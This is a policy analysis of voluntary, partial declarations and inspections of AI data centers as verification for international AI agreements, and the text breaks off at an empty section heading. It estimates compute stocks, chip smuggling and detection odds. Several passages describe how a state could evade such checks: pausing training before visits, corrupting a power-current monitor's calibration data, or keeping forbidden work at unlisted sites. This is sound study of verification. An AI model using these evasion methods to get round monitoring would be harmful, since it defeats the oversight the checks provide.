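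The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is about companies and their models. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). By December 31, each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models, though *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal 2026) reports no penalty for missing the date. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The White House is also considering whether to make the commitments binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

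Each company hires its own auditors, whereas a state under a voluntary offer cannot choose an inspecting agency other than the IAEA or decide which listed plants the IAEA visits. The announced terms include no declaration of sites and no role for other governments. The signatories would also be a poor basis for such a declaration because they do not include Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle, three of the five largest owners of AI compute.

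The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel lets either government tell the other that something has gone wrong, but neither the channel nor the dialogue is a declaration of where their data centers are.

The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in November 2026, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The proposed topics do not include listing data centers. Independent checks could eventually include visits to them, but governments would first have to agree on who does the checking and whether the state or the checker chooses the site.

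## Could inspecting a few listed data centers build confidence?

Inspecting a few listed data centers could build confidence that inspections are workable and that operators describe those sites truthfully. It would give other governments much less reason to believe that the listing state is keeping its promises elsewhere, though they would have more reason if the state could not cheat without using the listed sites.

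### Practice before a treaty

The main reason to start with a few data centers is to learn how to run inspections. Suppose Norvia, the fictional state with 20 large data centers, lets foreign inspectors into one of its 400,000-chip campuses. Someone has to decide whether the inspectors may carry phones, who opens the server cabinets, and how to read a chip's serial number without interrupting a customer's work. A mistake over any of these would be embarrassing in a trial, but it could look like a violation under a treaty that two rivals were relying on.

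Nuclear inspections began with trials too, such as the IAEA's visits to American reactors in 1962. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar history behind the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. Technicians had worked for many years on ways to verify nuclear arms agreements before that treaty used them.

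Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash program could bring politically workable checks to a small number of key data centers in about a year, and that more robust systems covering more compute would take one to three years of intense effort. If governments signed a treaty before starting this work, they would have no reliable checks during that time. An offer like Norvia's would let them do some of the work before signing.

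A trial would also show whether an inspectorate could hire the people it needs. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari note that inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical-weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also warn that inspection procedures for AI would need continual revision. The procedures for chemical weapons date from 1997 and largely still hold, but AI capabilities change on cycles of six to 24 months. Inspectors with regular access to a few sites could find out which procedures were out of date.

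Companies will want to know what inspectors might learn about their business. Harack and colleagues are optimistic about in-person visits, because a visitor to a data center sees the layout, equipment and cables, which are what an inspector comes to check. Examining the computing itself is riskier. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The participants inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from several organizations without revealing the data. The demonstration relied on *confidential computing*, a set of features in recent AI chips that keep data hidden while the chip works on it.

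Harack thinks these features are probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on them if the United States or China tried hard to break in. It would therefore be reasonable to try out confidentiality rules at a listed commercial campus, but not at a military data center.

Finally, if inspectors visited Norvian companies with foreign competitors, those companies would bear some of the burden that a later treaty would place on everyone. That would ease the same commercial complaint that the nuclear offers addressed. None of these benefits depends on inspectors finding a violation.

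### When is an offer a sign of good faith?

Norvia's government would probably claim that the inspections show more than that. It might argue that a state must have good intentions if it invites inspections, because they are expensive and intrusive.

The expense isn't enough to prove this. An offer is evidence of good intentions only if it would cost more to a state that intends to cheat than to one that does not. Suppose that being trusted is worth 10 points to Norvia, and that hosting inspectors costs an honest Norvia 4 points in staff time and lost secrets. If a cheating Norvia would also pay 4, it would make the same offer and come out 6 points ahead. If it would pay 12, because it risked exposure or had to give up its best site for secret work, it would stay away. The offer separates the two cases when:

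cost to an honest state < value of being trusted < cost to a cheating state

Suppose a rival initially thinks Norvia is equally likely to be honest or cheating. If 80% of honest states and 80% of cheating states would make the offer, the chance that Norvia is honest is still 50% after it makes the offer. If 80% of honest states but only 20% of cheating states would make it, the chance rises to 80%.

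Inspections burden honest and cheating states about equally in staff time and lost secrets. A cheating state is worse off than an honest one only if it might get caught or if it loses computing power that it wanted for secret work. If Norvia can list 15 sites and leave out its three training campuses, it faces little of either problem, because it can do the secret work at the campuses. If it must list everything except its two military sites, it can cheat only by risking inspection or making do with 7% of its compute. The broader list is therefore better evidence of good faith, even if the inspections themselves are no more burdensome.

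Norvia's offer could still show that its companies can tolerate inspections, regardless of what they are training at other sites. President Johnson's 1967 offer was similarly evidence that businesses could tolerate inspections, but not evidence about American weapons.

States and companies may also be open for reasons unrelated to good faith. Krawec suggests that AI developers might volunteer extra information both to show that they take safety seriously and to prevent new regulation. Careless developers would want to avoid regulation at least as much as careful ones.

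Harack and colleagues describe an arrangement that would give a cheating state more to lose. A data center would encrypt each new model with two keys, one held by the state and one by the inspectors. The state could not use the model until the checks were finished and the inspectors handed over their key. This would delay an honest state somewhat, but a state that had broken the rules could lose a model that had taken months and a great deal of money to train. They say this would help show how serious a state was about demonstrating its compliance. But the arrangement only affects models trained at data centers that use it, so a state that could train its forbidden model at an unlisted site would not risk losing it.

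### What inspectors could check at a listed site

Published proposals for on-site checks assume a binding agreement, usually one that covers all large data centers. They apply to a voluntary list only by analogy, but an inspector at a listed data center would do much the same work under either arrangement.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart propose that states report where their AI chips are and how many each site holds, and keep a registry up to date. Inspectors would then visit and confirm that a random sample of the chips was present. They consider this technically feasible today. The obstacle is political, since states would have to let the inspectors in.

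A sample can be small because inspectors only need to hit one gap. Suppose 1% of the 400,000 chips that Norvia reports at a campus are missing. If inspectors look for 300 chips chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one missing is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The chance would be almost the same at a campus ten times as large. It would drop to 26% if only 0.1% of the chips were missing, but those 400 chips would be too few to matter much by themselves.

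A count of chips is accurate only on the day of the visit. Cameras and controls at the perimeter could show whether anyone moved chips afterward, and seals could show whether anyone had opened the equipment. Harack and colleagues would add heat and sound sensors, which can detect tampering without revealing what the chips are computing. They expect inspectors to be busy at a site early on, then return only occasionally, such as for random checks or when the operator replaces equipment. Baker and colleagues would also borrow the IAEA's practice of comparing a building with its declared design, to rule out hidden rooms full of chips.

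Checking what the chips are doing is much harder. One approach is to account for their time. In a 30-day month, 400,000 chips provide 288 million chip-hours. If the operator can show what the chips were doing for 95% of that time, the remaining 14.4 million chip-hours are equivalent to 20,000 chips running all month. Baker and colleagues count work on thousands of chips for several months as large-scale, so a 5% gap is still too big. Norvia would have to account for 99.5% of the time to reduce the gap to the equivalent of 2,000 chips.

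The operator's records could be false, so inspectors would have to test them. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning some of the declared jobs to see whether they produce the same results. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who had falsified one record in a thousand, however many records there were. But Norvia will not give its most valuable models to a rival's inspectors. The reruns would have to take place in a data center that both sides trusted to keep secrets, and Harack and colleagues say it is not yet clear that anyone can build one.

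Inspectors could also look for forbidden work by measuring the current a chip draws. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. Kimpson first recorded the current while the chip sat idle or did permitted work, such as answering users' requests. A monitor raised an alarm whenever the current looked different from those recordings. Kimpson then hid episodes of training among permitted work. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

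That is impressive for one chip running a small model. At the same false alarm rate, a campus with 400,000 monitored chips would produce about 45,000 false alarms an hour, although one false alarm is too few to establish a rate.

The method also depends on honest recordings of the permitted work. Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed one form of hidden training completely, and its behavior during permitted work showed no sign of the problem. Running some training openly as a test would not have exposed the fault either, because the monitor still detected the open training. In another experiment, Kimpson left some permitted work out of only one of the two parts of the recordings. The monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training, but an open test would have revealed this fault, since the monitor flagged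 only 0.17% of known training. It would be better to discover such faults at a listed site before a treaty depends on the equipment.

The table shows how ready the main checks are. The estimates are from Scher and Thiergart, except the one for network recorders, which is from the *Fingerprinting* paper.

| Check | What it could establish | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a random sample of chips | The declared chips are present | Now, if inspectors have access |
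| Cameras, seals and perimeter controls | Nobody has moved the chips or tampered with them | Now, if inspectors have access |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | The chips can answer users but cannot efficiently join a large training run | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
| Network recorders | The declared jobs account for the data entering and leaving | A small team might build a demonstration device in a few months |
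| Rerunning declared jobs | The operator's records are true | Needs a data center that both sides trust |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | The chips are where the operator says, and possibly what they are doing | One to two years to develop, then about a year to produce and install |
| New chips that securely report their location | The chips are where the operator says, without a visit | At least two years, then more than a year to replace enough older chips |

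In their November 2024 report, Scher and Thiergart count their time estimates from whenever serious work starts. In April 2026, Harack still expected a more complete system to need a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

Visits would still be necessary with new equipment. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a way to monitor existing AI hardware that could in principle use off-the-shelf parts, but the method relies on guards and inspections to ensure that the devices are correctly installed and wired.

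For now, inspectors could confirm that the declared chips are present and stay in place, but not reliably determine what they are doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a draft treaty that would require a state to switch off its chips if inspectors could not get enough assurance about how they were being used. Inspectors would then verify that the chips stayed off. Under a voluntary offer modeled on the nuclear ones, the chips would keep running despite this uncertainty.

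### The odds of finding a violation

Even perfect checks can only find a violation at a site that inspectors visit. Suppose a state lists *N* data centers and inspectors visit *n* of them, chosen at random. One listed site is breaking the rules, and inspectors who visit it have a probability *q* of noticing. The chance that they visit it is *n/N*, so the chance that they find the violation is:

*qn/N*

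With 300 listed sites, five inspections and a 90% chance of noticing, that is 0.9 × 5 ÷ 300, or 1.5%. (The numbers are illustrative, but the US nuclear list is about that long.)

More violations are easier to find. If ten of the 300 sites are breaking the rules, each visit has a 3% chance of exposing one of them, and the chance that at least one of the five visits succeeds is about:

1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 14%

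A small chance of being caught can still deter a state if the penalty is severe enough. If that chance is 1.5%, the penalty would have to be about 67 times what the state hoped to gain by cheating. Repeated inspections make detection more likely. If inspectors drew five new sites every year and a single violation continued for ten years, their chance of finding it would also be about 14%. But a training run may last only three months, which would give inspectors one draw at most.

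These figures assume that the violation is at a listed site. If the probability of that is *r*, the chance of finding it becomes:

*rqn/N*

If the violation is equally likely to be on or off the list, the 1.5% chance of finding it falls to 0.75%. The chance is zero if the state can always use an unlisted site, because *r* is then zero. Adding inspectors would not fix this. Even if they visited all 300 listed sites and never missed a violation, their chance of success would rise only to *r*, which is still zero for a state that keeps its forbidden work off the list.

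The 90% figure is also too high for some violations. A week's notice of an inspection will not help an operator much if thousands of chips are missing, but an operator conducting a forbidden training run can pause it the day before the inspectors arrive and resume it when they leave. The inspectors would then learn little unless cameras, network recorders or similar equipment had already been running.

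The IAEA does not pick nuclear facilities for inspection at random, and a body inspecting data centers probably wouldn't either. Choosing deliberately can work much better. If Norvia lists 18 sites and inspectors visit three at random, they have a 15% chance of finding a single violation. If the violation requires a campus of 400,000 chips and only three sites are that large, inspectors can visit those three and have a 90% chance of finding it.

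Inspectors had a similar advantage under the INF Treaty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that for 13 years, 30 Americans lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left to confirm that none carried a banned SS-20 missile. Watching that one site was worthwhile because a missile made there had to leave through the gate. Inspecting a few data centers would be as valuable only if the forbidden work had to happen in them.

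If inspectors choose sites deliberately, a cheating state may be able to predict their choices. The IAEA selects nearly the same nuclear facilities each year. If inspectors always went to Norvia's three campuses, the operators of its other 15 listed sites would soon learn not to expect a visit. Inspectors might do best to visit the campuses every time and pick a few of the other sites at random, so that each has some chance of being inspected.

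### Could a clean report mislead?

A government that reads too much into a clean report might move its intelligence analysts to other work or relax its own precautions, and could end up worse off than with no inspections. Governments made this mistake with Iraq before 1991, and a state that chooses its own list could deliberately encourage it. Norvia could open its 15 smaller sites, pass every inspection and announce that three-quarters of its data centers had been found in order.

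Defenders of partial inspections can reply that the problem in this story is the announcement. Suppose the inspectors published this instead: "We looked for 300 of the 20,000 chips declared at one site and found all 300. We did not check what they were computing. Norvia did not offer us its three largest sites." No careful reader would take that as clearing the whole country, and it might prompt questions about the three sites Norvia left out. The IAEA's conclusion about the nuclear-weapon states is similarly narrow and accurate.

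This is a good defense of the inspectors, but careful wording often gets lost when others repeat it. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International ran an account of the IAEA's work in 2024 under a headline saying safeguards were "strengthened across 190 states". The article separates the states by type of agreement, but someone who read only the headline would not learn that in five of those states the conclusion covered material at just ten facilities.

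Governments are the main audience for these reports, and those with their own experts are less likely to make that mistake. The risk is greatest when leaders want to be reassured, or when the inspected state presents its offer as proof of good faith. If Norvia described its offer as a trial of inspection methods, the description would be more accurate and raise fewer false hopes.

Even if the inspectors' report is worded accurately, its readers would need to know roughly how much compute is off the list, and inspectors cannot measure that at the listed sites. Harack and colleagues imagine a perfect verification system that covers 80% of a state's computing hardware, and ask how worried other states should be about the remaining 20%. They find that it depends on what the agreement is for. If the forbidden work needs half of the state's compute, the unseen 20% is too small to do it at the same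 speed, but if the work needs only 5%, the unseen part could do it four times over.

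## How much AI compute could stay off the list, and could it be found?

A country with a large AI industry could keep hundreds of thousands of advanced chips off its list, and possibly more than a million. Other governments would probably find the largest unlisted data centers but could easily miss small ones. Even after finding a site, they could not tell from outside what its chips were computing.

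### Where a violation would happen

Governments know that the nuclear-weapon states keep weapons material outside safeguards, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows it. So when the IAEA reports that the plutonium at a storage site in South Carolina is in order, they don't conclude that the United States has no nuclear weapons.

The analogy with data centers is weakest here. Suppose Norvia and its rivals agree not to train models above a certain size, and Norvia lists 15 of its 20 large data centers. If Norvia decided to train a forbidden model, it would do so at one of the other five. Leaving facilities off the list does no harm to the nuclear treaty, but it would defeat the purpose of this agreement. The nearest nuclear equivalent would be a treaty that limited the number of American warheads but allowed inspections only at American power stations.

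The analogy works better if there is no limit on AI development. If Norvia has made no promise about its models, it cannot break one at its unlisted data centers, and inspections at the listed sites can still provide practice. Problems arise when governments agree to a limit that applies to all of a state's compute but check only the part that the state offers.

A state with this much freedom to choose what it lists would rarely need to hide a data center, since secrecy is useful only when the rules require the state to list the site. It could build the data center openly, announce it to the press and still leave it off the list.

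### Which checks a partial list supports

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of AI rules into four tasks:

1. Confirm that each declared job is what the operator says it is. For example, the operator really did train this model on this data.
2. Confirm that the declared job follows the rules, perhaps by running required safety tests on the model.
3. Confirm that known data centers are not also doing large jobs that nobody declared.
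4. Confirm that nobody has a large hidden cluster of chips, either inside a known data center or somewhere else.

If a verifier completes all four tasks, there is nowhere left for a large violation to take place. A partial list supports the first three tasks at the listed sites, as far as the technology allows, and also lets inspectors look for hidden rooms in the listed buildings. It doesn't help with any of the four tasks anywhere else.

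Even perfect inspections at Norvia's 15 listed sites would reveal nothing about how the five unlisted sites, which hold two-thirds of its compute, were being used.

Small gaps can also add up. A state might combine unexplained computing time at its listed sites with a small unlisted cluster, and neither would look large enough to matter on its own. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as setting the threshold for each task at half the amount that would count as a violation.

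They also describe six "layers" of verification, each a family of methods that could in principle complete all four tasks, so that if one layer failed, the others would still work. The last column of the table gives reasoning about how well each layer would work under a partial list.

| Layer | How it works | Use at an unlisted site |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of what they run, for confidential analysis | None, unless the state shares the records |
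| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared jobs | None, because someone has to install them |
| Analog sensors | Sensors measure things like power use, to check that the declared jobs add up to all the computing done | None, for the same reason |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations confidentially | Possible, if staff know the rules and can report safely |
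| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Possible, if the state makes staff available |
| National intelligence | Governments use human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | Possible without the state's consent |

A partial list removes much of the redundancy that the six layers were meant to provide, because the three technical layers don't apply at unlisted sites. That leaves the three that depend on people. Baker and colleagues consider those three the most readily available but are unsure how well they work, since that depends on how many people are in on a violation and how loyal they are. They treat satellite images and public information only as supplements, but under a partial list governments would have to rely on these much more.

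### Counting the world's chips

Outsiders can estimate how many AI chips exist from chipmakers' sales and prices. If a chipmaker reports $30 billion in sales and its chips cost about $30,000 each, it sold about 1 million chips. If the average price was really $25,000, it sold 1.2 million, so a $5,000 error in the price makes the estimate 200,000 chips too low.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses roughly this method for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, drawing on company reports, analysts' estimates and news coverage. Most of its 90% ranges extend about a factor of 1.5 above and below the central figure. Its estimates are most certain for Nvidia, which discloses the most, and least certain for the chips Amazon designs for itself.

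In total, about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. This appears to be what Koopmanschap and Barten mean by 20.2 million "chips". The number of physical chips is lower, because a newer Nvidia B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

Of that total, 4.5 million H100-equivalents were not assigned to a particular company. About 1.1 million belonged to Chinese customers as a group, and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace all but about a million of the 4.5 million, and they use that remainder as a rough upper limit on the largest cluster anyone could be hiding.

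But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks chips by owner, not by country. The big American companies also build data centers abroad, so adding up their chips would overstate the American stock by an unknown amount. To compare a state's list with its total compute, an inspectorate would need to know that total, and the best public data does not contain it.

### How much compute does China have?

Researchers have studied China's compute unusually closely because of American export controls. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up four sources:

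| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the world's AI compute. A companion article estimated the total from the needs of Chinese AI companies instead and also reached about 2.8 million. The match between the two estimates is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident only that its figure is right to within an order of magnitude.

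More than a third of this compute is outside China, in places like Malaysia, so a Chinese list would not include it. It would appear on the host country's list or on none. China could therefore list all the compute on its own territory while Chinese companies trained models elsewhere. ChinaTalk doubts that these companies could pool their scattered foreign chips for large-scale training, but a single foreign site could still be substantial.

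Smuggled chips are the hardest to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods to estimate that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

One way to estimate how much compute has been smuggled into China is to extrapolate from known cases. Indictments and news reports describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents as diverted or missing, about nine-tenths of them in two alleged schemes. Epoch AI guessed that between 10% and 80% of smuggling comes to light, which would put the total anywhere from 375,000 H100-equivalents (if 80% is known) to 3 million (if 10% is). After discounting for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, Epoch AI's central estimate from this method is about 530,000.

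The other method starts with the dealers who sell restricted chips inside China. Reporters have found dozens of them and learned roughly how much some sell. Multiplying the number of dealers by the sales of each, and adding chips that bypass dealers, gives about 700,000.

Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. A single case can move these estimates a lot. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news broke of one alleged scheme.

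Trade records offer another check, similar to the IAEA's check on uranium shipments. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling but does not show where the servers went next.

Purchasing records can be more specific. The research organization C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, bundled into larger contracts, between July 2025 and January 2026. That is a tiny fraction of the hundreds of thousands of chips that the estimates imply.

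The smuggling estimates matter for a declaration because they show that large numbers of chips can disappear from sellers' records even while a powerful government is trying to track them. Chips that reach China in violation of American law could still appear on a Chinese list. But the receiving country's government may not have a full count either, in which case it could submit an incomplete list in good faith.

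### Subtracting the verified chips

In principle, outsiders can calculate undeclared capacity by subtracting the compute verified at listed sites from an estimate of the national stock.

Suppose outsiders estimate a country's stock at 10 million chips, give or take 10%, and inspectors verify 9.5 million. The true stock could be as high as 11 million, so anywhere from zero to 1.5 million chips could remain unverified. Inspectors would seem to have covered 95% of the stock, but the unverified chips could fill fifteen clusters of 100,000 chips each.

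The same problem would affect an honest state that listed everything. If it had 10 million chips and inspectors verified them all, outsiders still could not rule out another million. They would need to know the national stock to within 1% to rule out one extra cluster of 100,000 chips.

Current estimates are far less accurate than that. Excluding compute rented abroad, ChinaTalk's central figures for China add up to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. The low ends of its three ranges add up to 1.1 million and the high ends to 3 million, though this somewhat overstates the uncertainty because all three estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. If China listed sites with 1.5 million H100-equivalents and inspectors verified every one, the unlisted remainder would be between zero and 1.5 million, with a central estimate of about 300,000. The upper figure is again equivalent to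 fifteen clusters of 100,000, although China's stock is less than a fifth of the one in the first example.

A remainder of that size could support a leading AI developer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers were using for all purposes in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
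| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The upper figure of 1.5 million exceeds the central estimate for three of the five developers. Even the central remainder of 300,000 is about three times what OpenAI had at the end of 2023. These developers also use some of their chips to serve customers, whereas a secret project could use all of its chips for research and training.

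Subtracting the chips in use from the chips sold can also produce false alarms. Epoch AI estimated that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 and about 16 million were running, assuming a three-month delay between sale and use. The other 4 million would appear to be missing, though most were probably in transit or waiting to be installed. The sales totals also include chips that have since worn out. An agreement would need rules for reporting chips that are stored, in transit or scrapped, or honest states could come under suspicion.

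Any estimate also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026. Those chips alone added more compute than ChinaTalk's central estimate for all the chips in China. The same percentage error also covers more chips as stocks grow, so an error of 10% is 1 million chips in a stock of 10 million but 2.5 million in a stock of 25 million.

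### Finding the buildings

Subtracting the listed compute from the total shows how much is unlisted, but not where it is. To find unlisted sites, outsiders can look for large buildings with unusual cooling and power supplies, then check what they see against building permits, company documents and suppliers' sales records.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used commercial satellite images to estimate computing capacity at a Huawei campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. The buildings in its three zones look nearly identical, but those in one zone have far fewer cooling towers, so they probably do not hold powerful AI chips. In the other two zones, Cottier and Bye found four finished buildings with dense cooling equipment. From the type, size and number of cooling units, they estimated that the four could support 286 megawatts of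 computing equipment.

Cottier and Bye also looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image seems to show water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, colored "ghosts" around the cooling fans indicate that the fans were turning. They concluded that three of the four buildings were running.

The images could not show which chips were inside. Cottier and Bye inferred the chip models from Huawei's estimated sales when each building opened, and estimated that the campus held about 113,000 chips, equal to 81,000 H100s. Their 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000. Outsiders can thus find a large campus and tell that it is operating, but their estimates of its computing power may still span a factor of about four. Using the Horinger figure to check Huawei's sales would be partly circular, because it depends on estimates of those sales.

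Smaller sites have fewer distinctive features. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how they change with size:

- **10,000 H100-equivalents** draw about 10 megawatts. The site needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which would look odd on a building of only about 2,000 square meters.
- **1,000 H100-equivalents** draw about 1 megawatt. The cooling equipment resembles what is on the roof of a hospital or hotel.
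- **100 H100-equivalents** fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of software for finding data centers in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

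Electricity records become less useful at about the same size. A utility would notice a customer drawing a steady 10 megawatts, but factories and cryptocurrency mines do that too. Outsiders would also need the utility's cooperation, which a state with something to hide would not allow, whereas they can use satellites without anyone's permission.

These limits assume the state is not trying to hide the site. If it is, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can completely rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal. A site with 100,000 would have roughly as much compute as OpenAI had in total at the end of 2023.

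Using several methods together improves the odds of finding an undeclared site. If satellite analysis and power records each had a 60% chance of exposing a site, and they failed independently, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 84%. The combined chance is often lower because the methods tend to miss the same sites. A smaller site has less cooling, uses less power and employs fewer people, so it is harder to find by every method.

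### After a site is found

Whether an unlisted campus breaches the agreement depends on the rules for the list. If Norvia promised to list everything except military sites, leaving out a civilian campus would be a breach, and Norvia would have to explain the omission or claim that the campus was military. If Norvia may list whatever it likes, other governments would learn from the discovery only that Norvia has more compute than it declared. On terms like those of the nuclear agreements, inspectors could not demand entry in either case.

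The images would not show what the campus was used for. Baker and colleagues point out that locating a data center is far from determining how it is used. Two identical buildings with the same cooling could have different uses, one to answer customers' questions and the other to train a forbidden model.

Someone who works there might know. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is optimistic about whistleblower programs and interviews, which have strong precedents and could expose many kinds of violation. Large projects are more vulnerable to them. Suppose each person who knows about a forbidden project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If 500 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is:

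1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

If only 50 people know, the chance falls to 22%. The 0.5% figure is invented, and a state could push the true figure much lower by choosing loyal staff and punishing informers.

A partial list also makes whistleblowing harder. An electrician who wires an unlisted data center has seen a violation only if the state must list every site. If the state may leave sites out, only people who know what the chips are computing have anything to report, and they are a much smaller group.

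### Will detection get easier or harder?

The optimistic case for finding undeclared compute rests on the chip supply chain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten think this could work because so few companies are involved. Production depends on TSMC and ASML, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need. If every new chip went to a monitored site, governments would only have to search for chips made before the agreement.

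Those older chips would become a smaller share of the total. Suppose someone is hiding 1 million H100-equivalents out of a world stock of 20 million, or 5%. If the stock grew 2.5 times a year for two years, it would reach 125 million, and the hidden chips would be less than 1% of it.

That is reassuring if governments fear losing a race, because a rival with 1% of the world's compute is not much of a threat. It is less reassuring if they fear that someone will build a model that is dangerous in itself, because the hidden chips can do as much as before, and better methods will let them do more.

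Technical progress could make a forbidden training run easier to hide, which supports the skeptics. If a run needs 400,000 chips for three months today, and researchers halve the necessary computing each year, 100,000 chips could do it in the same time after two years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that progress in *distributed training*, in which separate data centers work on one model, would let a state spread a large run over sites that are each too small to be noticed. It suggests that even fairly small data centers may need monitoring.

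Chips are also improving in ways that the usual unit, the H100-equivalent, does not capture. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that raw computing power grew 2.6 times in a year, while capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times. An estimate of undeclared H100-equivalents could therefore understate how many agents the undeclared chips can run.

The supply chain may become harder to watch as well. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China, at least on paper. American and Taiwanese sales records reveal less about a country that makes its own chips. But Huawei's chips are less efficient than Nvidia's, so a cluster of them needs more power and cooling for the same computing, which should make it easier to spot.

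Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail as the amount of compute needed for a violation shrinks. How soon it fails depends on the agreement's compute threshold. One of the proposals they compare would ban clusters larger than about 100,000 H100s, which outsiders have a good chance of finding. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require monitoring above just 16 H100s, which fit in two servers, and no method of observing from outside could enforce that requirement.

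Tracking new chips would also require a commitment from the state about where they will go, which a voluntary list of data centers does not include. Chipmakers could report how many chips they sold to the state, which would improve the estimate of its total stock, but inspectors could not follow the chips to an unlisted site.

Baker and colleagues do not expect verification to prevent violations forever, because chips and training methods will keep improving. They think governments could use it to monitor the most advanced AI, so that they can understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities spread. For that purpose, finding the largest unlisted campuses would be valuable even if many small clusters went unnoticed, but governments would still need a way to learn what was being trained there.

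## What stricter terms would make a partial declaration worth more?

A partial declaration would be worth more if the state had to list every data center that met fixed criteria and could not easily remove any from the list. A right to visit unlisted sites would also help, though governments have had such a right for chemical weapons since 1997 and have never used it.

Three existing or recent arrangements rely on states' declarations but bind states more tightly than the voluntary offers do: India's agreement with the IAEA, the Chemical Weapons Convention, and New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

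### India chose its list but cannot easily shrink it

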